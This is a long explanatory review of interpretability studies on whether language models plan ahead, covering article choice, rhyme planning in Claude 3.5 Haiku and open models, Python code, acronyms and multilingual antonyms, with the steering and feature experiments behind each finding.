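Here $d$ has length 1. Changing $\alpha$ changes only how strongly the invented word resembles words that start with a vowel sound. The researchers placed the word in a Chinese sentence, asked for an English translation and measured the probabilities of "a" and "an" after "I saw". As $\alpha$ moved from the average for consonant words to the average for vowel words, all three models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The preference for "an" was weaker than the preference for "a", which fits the imbalance Hanna and Ameisen found.

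These models can therefore choose an article from the sound of a noun without having memorised the pair. Kim and Lee also report that the models predict the coming word before writing the article and use its sound. In their translation task, however, the Chinese sentence already contained the noun, so the models did not have to come up with it. This may be why models of this size succeeded, while the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a" after a description.

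### Spanish and Chinese

The Spanish results were much weaker. Recall of "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and no model got "el" right every time. Setting the planning features to zero or multiplying them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to a shortage of planning features on these prompts.

Some of the features they did find responded to the English word for the answer. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a feature for "octopus" would not be enough to choose between "el" and "la" unless the network also used the gender of "pulpo". The researchers suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at languages other than English and Chinese.

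They therefore tried Chinese, which places a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The noun determines the measure word. Using ten sentences, they weakened the features for one sentence's noun and strengthened those for another's. The measure word changed to the expected one in about 20% to 52.2% of cases, and the rate generally rose with model size.

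The effect was about half as large when the researchers held the other features fixed, so much of it was direct, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The test used only ten sentences, but it suggests that the use of a coming noun is not limited to English grammar.

### Steering the answer from the question

All the feature experiments used Qwen-3, partly because few other models of similar ability had transcoders. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used steering instead, so it could cover 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the paper is about rhyme, but it also covers short answers to questions.

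The researchers paired similar nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", or "actor" and "doctor". They used ten pairs in both orders, making 20 in total. For each noun, an AI model wrote questions that strongly suggested it. The researchers kept only questions that at least two of three small models answered correctly, then used 13 per noun to compute the steering directions and five to test them.

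To steer a model from "whale" to "elephant", the researchers subtracted its average activation on whale questions from its average on elephant questions and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They then added the result at a single token while the model processed a whale question, before it started its answer. They used the question mark or one of its neighbours, whichever worked best.

Maar and colleagues report that in all 23 models, steering towards a noun that takes "an" made answers with "an" more common and answers with "a" less common, and steering in the other direction had the opposite effect. Since the article comes before the noun, they take this as evidence of backward planning.

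The noun itself was harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering the model toward the other noun produced it much less often than asking a question that suggested it. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" The researchers think information about the answer is probably spread across several positions and layers, so a change at one position leaves some of it intact.

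Another difficulty is that the steering direction may include a signal for the article itself. The direction is the difference between the averages for the elephant questions, which lead to "an", and the whale questions, which lead to "a". Steering could then change the article directly, and the new article would make the matching noun more likely.

Maar and colleagues examined a similar possibility for verbs in a small experiment on Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". Steering the model from 3 towards 1 made it write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the changed verb alone cannot explain the changed number.

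This example was unusually successful. Across the test questions, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number, which suggests that some of the effect on the verb did not depend on a planned number.

Maar and colleagues conclude that models plan in this way from 1 billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found consistent success on the article task only at 14 billion. The two groups used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen counted how often a model preferred "an" without any intervention. Maar and colleagues measured whether an intervention shifted the balance between the articles, on questions they had selected partly because small models could answer them. A model could respond to the intervention and still write "a" too often without it, as the mid-sized Qwen-3 models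 did until researchers strengthened their planning features.

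## How Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. A rhyming line can require looking further ahead, because the rhyming word comes last. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", it wrote six words before the rhyme.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If the model improvises the rhyme, as the researchers expected, the attribution graph should show that the features that decide it are mostly active at the last position, after "starving". If the model plans, features for "rabbit" should be active before the second line begins and should influence the words that lead up to "rabbit".

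Anthropic says its researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. One reader of the company's announcement on the forum LessWrong found this shocking, because models as old as GPT-2 had written verse that seemed impossible without anticipating the rhyme. A member of the team replied that they had not doubted planning in general, but that they had several hypotheses and planning was not obviously the best one until they saw the evidence.

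Researchers label features by hand, so they might favour labels that fit the result they hope for. That is less of a worry here because the labels supported the hypothesis the team had meant to rule out.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:", followed by the first line and a line break. Lindsey and colleagues traced backwards from the output "rabbit" without assuming that the line break mattered. Their search could have found contributing features at any position.

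The path researchers found starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features at that word activate others for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These in turn activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features are active at the line break, before the model writes any of the second line. They help activate a group of features labelled "say rabbit" at the last position, and this group raises the score of "rabbit".

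The full graph also includes features that promote sounds from earlier in a possible last word, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". A late feature active just before "rabbit" lowers that word's score but raises the scores of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features that lower the score of the likely next word. They suspect, but are not certain, that these features help regulate the model's confidence.

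The forward pass that predicts "His" therefore also computes features for a word the model writes six words later.

The model also stores information at line breaks in contexts other than the couplet. Lindsey and colleagues often found features for harmful requests active on the line breaks after a user's message. Earlier researchers had predicted the topics of coming paragraphs from activations at the line breaks between paragraphs, though this does not show that the model uses the information.

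Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not show why attention at "starving" looked back to the line break.

### Steering at the line break

To test the graph, the researchers first intervened only at the line break and measured the probability of the last word. In some runs they suppressed the features for the planned words or the rhyme sound, and in others they injected features for different words or sounds. These changes strongly affected which word the model would put last.

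They then tested whether the position of the intervention mattered. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature, one token at a time. They had found the "green" feature in a separate poem, where it played the same role as the "rabbit" features here. It is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when misspelled. The intervention affected the last word only when they applied it at the line break.

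This result was partly expected, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break, leaving nothing to suppress elsewhere. But the researchers could inject "green" anywhere, and injecting it later in the line had no effect, even though those positions are closer to the word it was meant to change.

If the model had been improvising, intervening near the end of the line should have worked best. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test to distinguish planning from improvisation. It classifies a feature as improvisation if the feature represents a later word but affects that word only from the position just before it.

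### How "rabbit" leads to "like"

To check whether the early choice of "rabbit" also affects the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the word "like". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features at the line break activate a group of features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". This group promotes "like".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit". Nainani and colleagues give the end of the new line as "a powerful habit". A comparison using "like" is a natural way to connect his hunger to a rabbit, but "habit" doesn't need one because hunger can itself be a habit.

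The "rabbit" features therefore affect the line at least three words before "rabbit" appears. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning, and it spans more words than the "an accountant" example.

### Rewriting the whole line

The researchers repeated the interventions at the line break and had the model rewrite the entire second line. They drew 500 samples for each intervention to estimate how often each last word appeared. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Injecting "green" led it to write a line ending in "green" that Anthropic describes as sensible, though it no longer rhymed.

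The rhyme was lost even though the first line still ended in "grab it" and the model could attend to it at every step. The rhyme therefore seems to matter mainly when the model selects candidate words. Once the line break holds a different word, the model writes towards that word whether or not it rhymes.

This conclusion depends on how strongly the researchers steered the model. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that they did not publish the steering strength. Strong enough steering might override a rhyme check that normally works.

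The researchers also injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, this figure probably combines the two words, which would mean 35 lines out of 50.

One of these poems began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and the model's usual second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." Both new lines suit the moonlit opening and use the injected word naturally.

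The model had more trouble with a poem about a bot named Claude. In the usual second line, the bot's responses "were never flawed". With "green" injected, the line became "who tried to be helpful and green."

That line is clumsy, but in these examples "green" comes last even where it makes little sense. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that injecting "green" only made the poem more likely to be about green things, since the word could then have appeared anywhere in the line, as in "green fields". The feature is not specific to line endings, so the model seems to treat a word represented at the line break as the word to end on.

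In another published example, given the line "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," and the "rabbit" injection, the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare," which ends in a different word from the one injected. The feature may therefore represent the animal as well as the word. This line appears in a table of successes, so it is unclear how strictly the researchers counted successes to reach the 70% figure.

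### Why this is more than a forecast

Even a model that improvised could represent "rabbit" early, since the word is fairly predictable after a line that mentions a carrot and ends with "grab it". Such a representation could correctly predict the ending without influencing it.

Lindsey and colleagues argue that the "rabbit" features are more than such a forecast because the model represents several candidate words at once, and changing which one is strongest changes what it writes.

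The second reason is stronger. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed both the ending and the words before it, whereas changing a forecast does not change the weather. Several active candidates would not show planning on their own, because a forecast can also list several outcomes with different probabilities.

The two reasons are stronger together. In the suppression test, the researchers weakened "rabbit" without injecting "habit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit", a word it already represented.

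The wording had already changed at the position of "like", in a way that suited "habit". That is hard to explain if the model generated the rest of the line without a plan and selected "habit" only at the end, as the next-best rhyme.

The plan in this case is a single word. The experiments do not show that the model also planned the other words of the line. Lindsey and colleagues note that the model seems to represent alternative endings in parallel, each with its own features. More complex plans cannot each have a ready-made feature, and it is not yet known how a model would represent them.

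A commenter on Anthropic's post guesses that models plan in this way much more generally. The commenter's example is Python, where the first line of a function can include the type of value it returns. A model that writes this line has to anticipate code it has not yet written. The couplet experiments did not test this guess.

### One poem and a closed model

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that their transcoder may lack features for some of the words the model plans. Because of the second possibility, failing to find planning features in a poem is only weak evidence that the model improvised it.

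The 70% figure from the 25 poems measures how often the model writes towards a word that researchers have placed at the line break. A model could do that reliably and still seldom put a word there itself, so the figure does not show how often it does.

Jacopin separates the result for Claude into three claims: the steering works at only one position, that position is the line break and not the one just before the rhyme, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first claim alone would be compatible with improvisation, since the one effective position could be the one just before the rhyme. The evidence for planning therefore depends on the other two. The test that moved the steering from token to token used a single poem.

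Outside researchers cannot repeat that test on a closed model, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result from start to finish, as Jacopin notes. In a project report on Manifund, a research-funding website, one group complained that Anthropic had provided a single piece of evidence for a single prompt. The complaint is nearly accurate for the detailed trace, but too harsh overall given the sample of 25 poems. Maar and colleagues call the work a "prior qualitative study".

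Anthropic later studied a couplet with the "rabbit" ending in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a tool that converts activations into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the resulting descriptions show the model planning to end on "rabbit". This suggests that the finding is not limited to one model or tool. But both results come from Anthropic, and a description of an activation does not by itself show that the activation shaped the line.

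Tests on open models have given mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen changed both the rhyme and the words before it in larger Qwen-3 models, but Nainani and colleagues found that a small Gemma 2 model improvised when given the same line about the carrot.

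## Whether other models plan their rhymes

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break and then writes a line that leads up to it. Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in open models. Some found planning in every model they tested, while others found it in almost none. Some of these studies tested the same models, so differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement.

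Any model that writes a rhyme, whether it plans or improvises, must at some point use the sound at the end of the first line. It is therefore fairly easy to show that a model uses the sound, but harder to show that the words before the rhyme in the second line depend on it.

### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues ran the widest test, using the same 23 models they used for articles. These include a base version, with only pretraining, and an instruction-tuned version of every model except the largest Qwen-3, which had no open base version. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the one that contains "king" and "ring", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. For each family, they used 85 lines to compute steering directions and the other 20 for testing.

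For a change from rhyme family $C_1$ to family $C_2$, the paper prints the steering direction as

$$s_{C_1 \to C_2} = m \left( \sum_{p \in P_{C_2}} x(p) \;-\; \sum_{p \in P_{C_1}} x(p) \right)$$

Here $x(p)$ is the activation for first line $p$ at one layer and token, and $m$ is 1.5. As printed, the formula sums the activations of all 85 lines, which would make the direction 85 times as long as a difference of averages. The sums are probably a notation error, because the text describes averages throughout and a footnote's explanation for choosing 1.5 only makes sense for averages.

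The researchers added this direction at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model and pair of families, they used whichever layer and position had the largest effect. The model then wrote 50 versions of the second line for each test prompt.

In one example, the first line was "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When it was steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

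With steering, most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without it. The clear exceptions were Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), two base models that rhyme poorly anyway.

This success does not by itself show planning. Steering at the last word of the first line may replace the sound that the model later uses to choose a rhyme, in which case a model that improvised would also end its line in "light". The change from "where true joy will" to "bathed in a golden" is better evidence of planning, because those words come before the rhyme.

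### Predicting the last word again

Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test to measure such changes over many couplets. They take a second line that a model has written, remove its last word and discard the first line. The model then predicts the last word again, without any steering.

One of their examples is "And stood for years, enduring every trick", which follows a first line ending in "brick". In the test, the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that the words come from a poem or should rhyme with "brick". If it still tends to write "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick", the words it was given must themselves favour such an ending.

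Some rhymes occur by chance, so the researchers compared the rate for the correct rhyme family with the average rate for the others. The correct family was more common in all 23 models. Lines written under steering produced rhymes from the new family about as often as ordinary lines produced rhymes from their own. Maar and colleagues conclude that all these models plan backwards, and that the ability emerges at or below 1 billion parameters.

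A shared topic could produce some of this effect. A first line that ends in "night" probably describes darkness, so the second line may mention stars, which makes "light" a likely last word even if the model never planned it. Steering weakens this objection because the first line is then about something else. But a direction computed from lines ending in "night" and "light" may encode some of their meaning as well as their sound. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by replacing training lines when too many in a rhyme family ended in the same word.

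The test also doesn't show how early the preparation begins, because a line can pass even if the model changes only the two or three words before the rhyme. The paper also compares the model's probabilities at each position with and without steering. In one line by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, steering changed the most probable second word from "it" to "all", though the two sets of probabilities were still similar. They differed clearly at a later comma. So the planned rhyme can slightly influence a line from its start, at least in a large model.

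### The last word or the line break

Steering worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku only at the line break. Among the open models, Maar and colleagues found a marked effect there only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every open model.

A feature in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 is active on words that rhyme with "night" and also on the line break after the first line of a couplet. A line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme must have come from elsewhere. The feature is not active on the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in an 8-billion-parameter Llama is active on the rhyming words but not on the line break.

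They then blocked attention to these positions in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 while it wrote the second line. The model could still rhyme well with either position blocked, but not with both, and its regeneration score was highest when neither was blocked. Some of the information therefore seems to bypass the line break, which would explain why steering there was slightly less effective.

*Where's the Plan?* tests separately whether information about the rhyme is present at the line break and whether the model uses it. The study covers 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers first trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from activations at the line break, and compared them with probes on the first token the model wrote after it. The line-break probes' advantage in accuracy grew with model size,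 from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

Probes trained on ordinary text as a control did no better than word frequencies at predicting a token eight places ahead, the average distance from the line break to the rhyming word in the couplets. At the end of the first line, the models therefore seem to gather information about the coming rhyme.

The researchers tested whether the models use it by running each one on pairs of prompts that differed in the rhyming word. One prompt began "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the other ended that line in "fear". Both continued with "and hoped that", and the model completed the line. Copying activations from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt could make the model write "someone would appear".

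The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was the only model in which copying activations at the line break had a strong effect. Copying the activations of all layers there produced the other rhyme 67% of the time, compared with 85% at the last word of the first line. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3, the figures were 1% at the line break and 76% at the last word, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama they were 2% and 75%. No other model exceeded 7% at the line break, even where a probe could read the rhyme from the activations there.

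Copying one layer at a time showed that the last word controlled the rhyme in Gemma 3's early layers. Around layer 30, the last word's influence dropped and the line break's rose, to a peak of 63%. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the peak runs from 48% to 78%. But a steering experiment with ten rhyme schemes gave the same pattern in the three largest models.

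The two papers agree about the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and *Where's the Plan?* does not cover Gemma 2. Size alone cannot explain the results, since a Gemma with 9 billion parameters uses the line break and a Llama with 70 billion does not. How the models split text into tokens might matter, because Gemma 3 treats a comma and the following line break as two tokens, while Qwen-3 and Llama 3 merge them. But the smaller Gemma 3 models also keep them separate, and they do not use the line break.

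The position matters less to the question of planning than it may seem, because a model can read the rhyme directly from "fright" and still choose its next words to suit that rhyme. The copying experiments cannot show whether the model does this, because they supply the opening words of the line and record only the final rhyme.

### How the rhyme reaches the second line

Each attention layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different earlier positions. Maar and colleagues found two heads in the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that carry much of the information about the rhyme. They steered the model at the line break, recorded the output of these two heads, and copied only that output into a run without steering.

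In the couplet about the brick house, the unsteered model favoured "every trick" and the steered model favoured "sun and rain". The researchers measured the difference between the scores of the first tokens of these endings. It was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 when they copied the two heads. The share of the steering effect that the heads recovered is therefore

$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 0.89$$

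Across four couplets, the share ranged from 59% to 93%. The model came to prefer the new ending in the couplets with 59% and 93%, but it still slightly preferred the original in one with 66%. Four couplets are too few to give a reliable average, and the researchers chose positions where steering made a large difference.

Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they contribute significantly only at certain positions, usually near the end of the line. The model seems to make little use of the rhyme until late in the line, even though it is available from the start.

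Hanna and Ameisen used features and attribution graphs to find a similar delay in Qwen-3 models. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

One traced couplet was "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model starts the second line with little planning. Partway through, features for the approaching end of a line of poetry become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. Some features there mark the end of a line, and others represent the sound of "stayed". Attention brings the sound into the second line, where it remains active until the model writes "laid".

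The researchers tested each part of this account:

- Strengthening the features for an approaching line end made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words early. Sometimes a model kept on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- Suppressing these features reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model, on couplets that had all rhymed before. The text stayed fluent.
- Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had much the same effect, probably because attention then failed to find the right place.

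This mechanism is close to improvisation, because the model has already written much of the line when it detects that a rhyme is due and retrieves the sound it needs.

### Whether the new line suits the new rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen also steered Qwen-3 towards different rhymes. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added the features for another couplet's sound at seven times their normal strength. The 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time at best, and the new vowel appeared in up to 60% of lines.

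The intervention also changed the middle of the line. In the two larger models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling did. But such a change is backward planning only if the new words suit the new rhyme.

The researchers took the original line and the steered line, removed the last word of each, and asked the model to finish each line. Unlike Maar and colleagues, they kept the first line in place and left the steering on. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both.

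With the steering then turned off, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time when given the steered line, so the new wording did little to prevent it. They rhymed almost every time when given the original line, but the experiment used only couplets that had originally rhymed.

Steering succeeded only about 40% of the time, so the new line could have done better than the old one. The result is therefore evidence against strong backward planning. It is weaker evidence against slight preparation, because the model could still look up the rhyme at the last position whichever line it was finishing. The rule for finding rhyme features also missed some, so part of the original rhyme probably remained in place. The 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models did show small differences in the direction expected if they were planning.

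In a small minority of couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 had a feature for the rhyming word before the model reached that word. One such feature promoted "night" while the model was still writing the phrase "in the night". The model could use such features to plan a short phrase without planning the whole line.

To test this, the researchers activated these features in the middle of simple children's stories, where nothing needed to rhyme. With the "night" feature, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". A "dream" feature led to phrases such as "recurring dream". However, only 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the intended word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it, and smaller models did worse.

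### The smallest models

The carrot couplet gives the most direct comparison with Claude. Given the same first line as Claude, the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues looked for a feature that met two criteria while the model was writing this line.

Future-token encoding requires the feature's output weights to promote a word that appears later. Precursor influence requires that suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

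No feature met both criteria at any step from "A" to "tasty". To produce "habit", the model used one group of features for sounds and another that responds to phrases expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab". The two groups combined only at the end. The model found a good ending without planning it, but this is a single couplet, and "crunchy" does little to prepare the reader for "habit".

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, at first seemed to find the opposite in the base version of the same model and in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The title uses "prolepsis" for an early decision that later layers do not correct. Jacopin suppressed features for one rhyme and injected a feature for another at each token in turn. In a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about", the model had to complete "And found a hidden passage". The probability of "around"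 stayed at about 5 in 100 million when the injection was at any token before the last, and jumped to 0.457 when it was at the last token.

That sharp rise resembles the result for Claude, and the original version of the paper described it as a replication. But the last token comes just before the missing rhyme, where an improvising model would also respond. A July 2026 correction acknowledges that the position differs from Claude's and reports that later experiments found no effect at the line break in these models. Jacopin plans to publish those experiments separately. As it stands, the finding fits the improvisation that Nainani and colleagues describe better than it fits planning.

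The base Gemma model never rhymed when Jacopin gave it only a first line. When the prompt also included another couplet as an example, it rhymed 78% of the time. A small model may therefore seem to lack a plan partly because the prompt doesn't make clear that a rhyme is wanted.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | Intervention | Position | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering by average differences | Last word of the first line; in two Gemma sizes also the line break | The line alone leads back to the right rhyme | All plan backwards |
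| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Weakening and strengthening rhyme features | End of the first line | The new line makes the new rhyme more likely | Forward planning in larger models; little backward planning |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Copying activations | Last word and line break | The final rhyme changes | Only the 27-billion Gemma 3 uses the line break |
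| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Suppressing features | Positions before the rhyme | A feature for the later word also changes the words before it | Improvisation in one couplet |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2, 2 billion; Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Suppressing and injecting features | Every token | Only one position has an effect | The effect is just before the rhyme |

The sharpest disagreement is between Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen. Both tested instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so neither size nor training explains it. The most likely cause is that they used different tests. A line that changes only in its last few words can lead back to the right rhyme more often than chance without measurably helping a model that can still look up the rhyme. Neither paper includes the other's test, which would be a direct way to check this.

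Differences in the interventions may widen the gap between the results. If the steering directions that Maar and colleagues used carry unwanted meaning, they could make a line seem better prepared for its rhyme than it is. Selecting individual features avoids some of that unwanted meaning but can leave part of the model's representation of the original rhyme unchanged.

Sparse features are not always the weaker tool. Jacopin tried six methods that do not use them, including steering by average differences, and none could redirect a rhyme in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Similar steering worked in all 23 models of the larger study, so this failure is better evidence about how the methods were set up than about what models represent.

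Planning a sound also differs from planning a word. Claude's features represented the word "rabbit", whereas most of the open-model experiments changed the rhyme family. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two words in the same family, "night" and "light", and found a much weaker effect. The probability of the intended word changed by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 50 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They had only a handful of suitable prompts for each word.

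This suggests that the models represent the sound early and choose the word later, which would make most of the results compatible. Having the sound available at any time would explain why steering works so widely, and choosing the word late would explain why most of the line is unaffected. None of these experiments shows an open model preparing most of a line for one particular word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

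Size probably affects planning within a model family. Larger Qwen-3 models respond better to steering and have more features for words a few tokens ahead, and the scores Maar and colleagues report generally rise with size. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning a specific word may require a larger model than those they tested. This is still a guess, and *Where's the Plan?* did not test its 70-billion-parameter Llama in this way.

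Instruction-tuned models also rhyme better and score higher on the regeneration test than their base versions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining might do little to encourage planning because it always supplies the correct preceding words, so a model never has to continue from its own badly prepared line. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has written, so the model may benefit more from preparing well.

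### Planning in code

Programs have stricter requirements than poems, and an otherwise sensible line can fail because one element is missing. Nainani and colleagues applied their two criteria to 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned, 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had solved. The tasks came from MBPP, a public benchmark with tests that check whether each program works.

In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort pairs of subjects and marks by the second value. After `sorted(marks`, it wrote a comma, and eight tokens later it wrote the "1" in `x[1]`, which tells Python to use that value. A feature was already promoting "1" while the model was predicting the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The comma seems to depend on the instruction that follows it, much as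 "an" depends on "accountant".

Another task asked for the $n$th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers. The model used the formula

$$T(n) = \frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

The researchers found a feature that promoted the "2" in this formula before the model wrote the opening bracket. Suppressing the feature made the model try a different method, in which the function calls itself, and the resulting program gave wrong answers.

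This second example is less convincing than it looks. The researchers trace the plan back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", near the beginning of the prompt. In the printed prompt format, "find" comes before the name of the number to compute. Because the model can attend only to the current and earlier words, the activation at "find" cannot depend on which formula the task requires. Suppressing the feature may have disrupted something more general. Features later in the prompt could still carry a plan. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the features they found seem to represent several unrelated things.

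The researchers classified 24 of the 60 tasks, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They excluded ambiguous cases. In some, the later token was already in the prompt, so the model might have copied it. In others, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense, which reveals little about what the feature normally does. The model sometimes switched between planning and improvisation within a single task, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it switched.

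The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It still had features that met the planning criteria. On the tetrahedral task, some of these features promoted the correct "2" and others promoted a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign produced the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose among plans it could already form.

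The scores alone are weak support for that conclusion. The researchers chose tasks that the instruction-tuned model had solved, so its score of 100% was guaranteed. The planning tasks may also have been harder, which would lower the base model's score for reasons unrelated to planning. The minus sign is better evidence, because when the researchers removed a competing plan, the base model wrote the correct formula.

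## Completing acronyms, translated phrases and facts about people

When a model plans a rhyme, it represents the rhyming word several tokens before writing it. Many completions don't need this preparation, because the model can work out the next token entirely in the forward pass that produces it. Researchers have traced such computations for an acronym, the opposite of a word and a question about an unfamiliar person.

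### Adding up the letters of an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The organisation is invented, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

In this model's vocabulary, "dag" is one token, and a separate token marks the capitals. The model therefore had to choose a single token that matched the initials of three words, whereas a person would write the D, the A and the G in turn.

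The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The "Digital" features activate features that promote tokens with a D in the first position. The "Analytics" and "Group" features do the same for an A in the second position and a G in the third. These letter features feed into groups labelled "say DA_" and "say DAG". The letter features and both groups raise the score of "dag".

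To test this, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" group. The word "National" has little effect in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly influences where the model attends, an effect their method cannot show.

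The "say DAG" features represent the whole acronym just before the model writes it, in layer 13 or later of the same forward pass that outputs the token. That is too late to count as planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Unlike "rabbit" in the couplet, "DAG" forms only at the last position, from letters that arrive separately.

When each letter is its own token, the model may not need to represent the whole acronym. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) examines three-letter acronyms that GPT-2 writes one letter at a time, and traces the predictions mainly to a few attention heads called letter movers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "CE" and must predict the "O" of "Officer". Letter movers attend from the latest letter to the capital at the start of the next word in the full phrase, and raise that capital's score.

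Letter features often only loosely match the word the model needs. In their joint review of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues report that models predicting a rhyme for "bent" use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", along with some for "-ent". They could not tell whether the model adds up these partial matches or the transcoder split one representation into several.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

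Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese to find out whether it works separately in each language.

The answer depends on an operation (finding an opposite), an operand (small) and a language. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness. Other features, at the opening quotation mark, track the language of the text and help select the right word for "large". Most of the computation is common to the three languages, and the last step is specific to each.

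Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the most influential features varied more across prompts than the active features did.

The researchers then replaced each part of the computation in turn.

| Part replaced | Position | New features | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last token, middle layers | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
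| Operand | The word for "small" | Heat features from the English word "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Last token, first few layers | Features for another language | The word for "large" in the new language |

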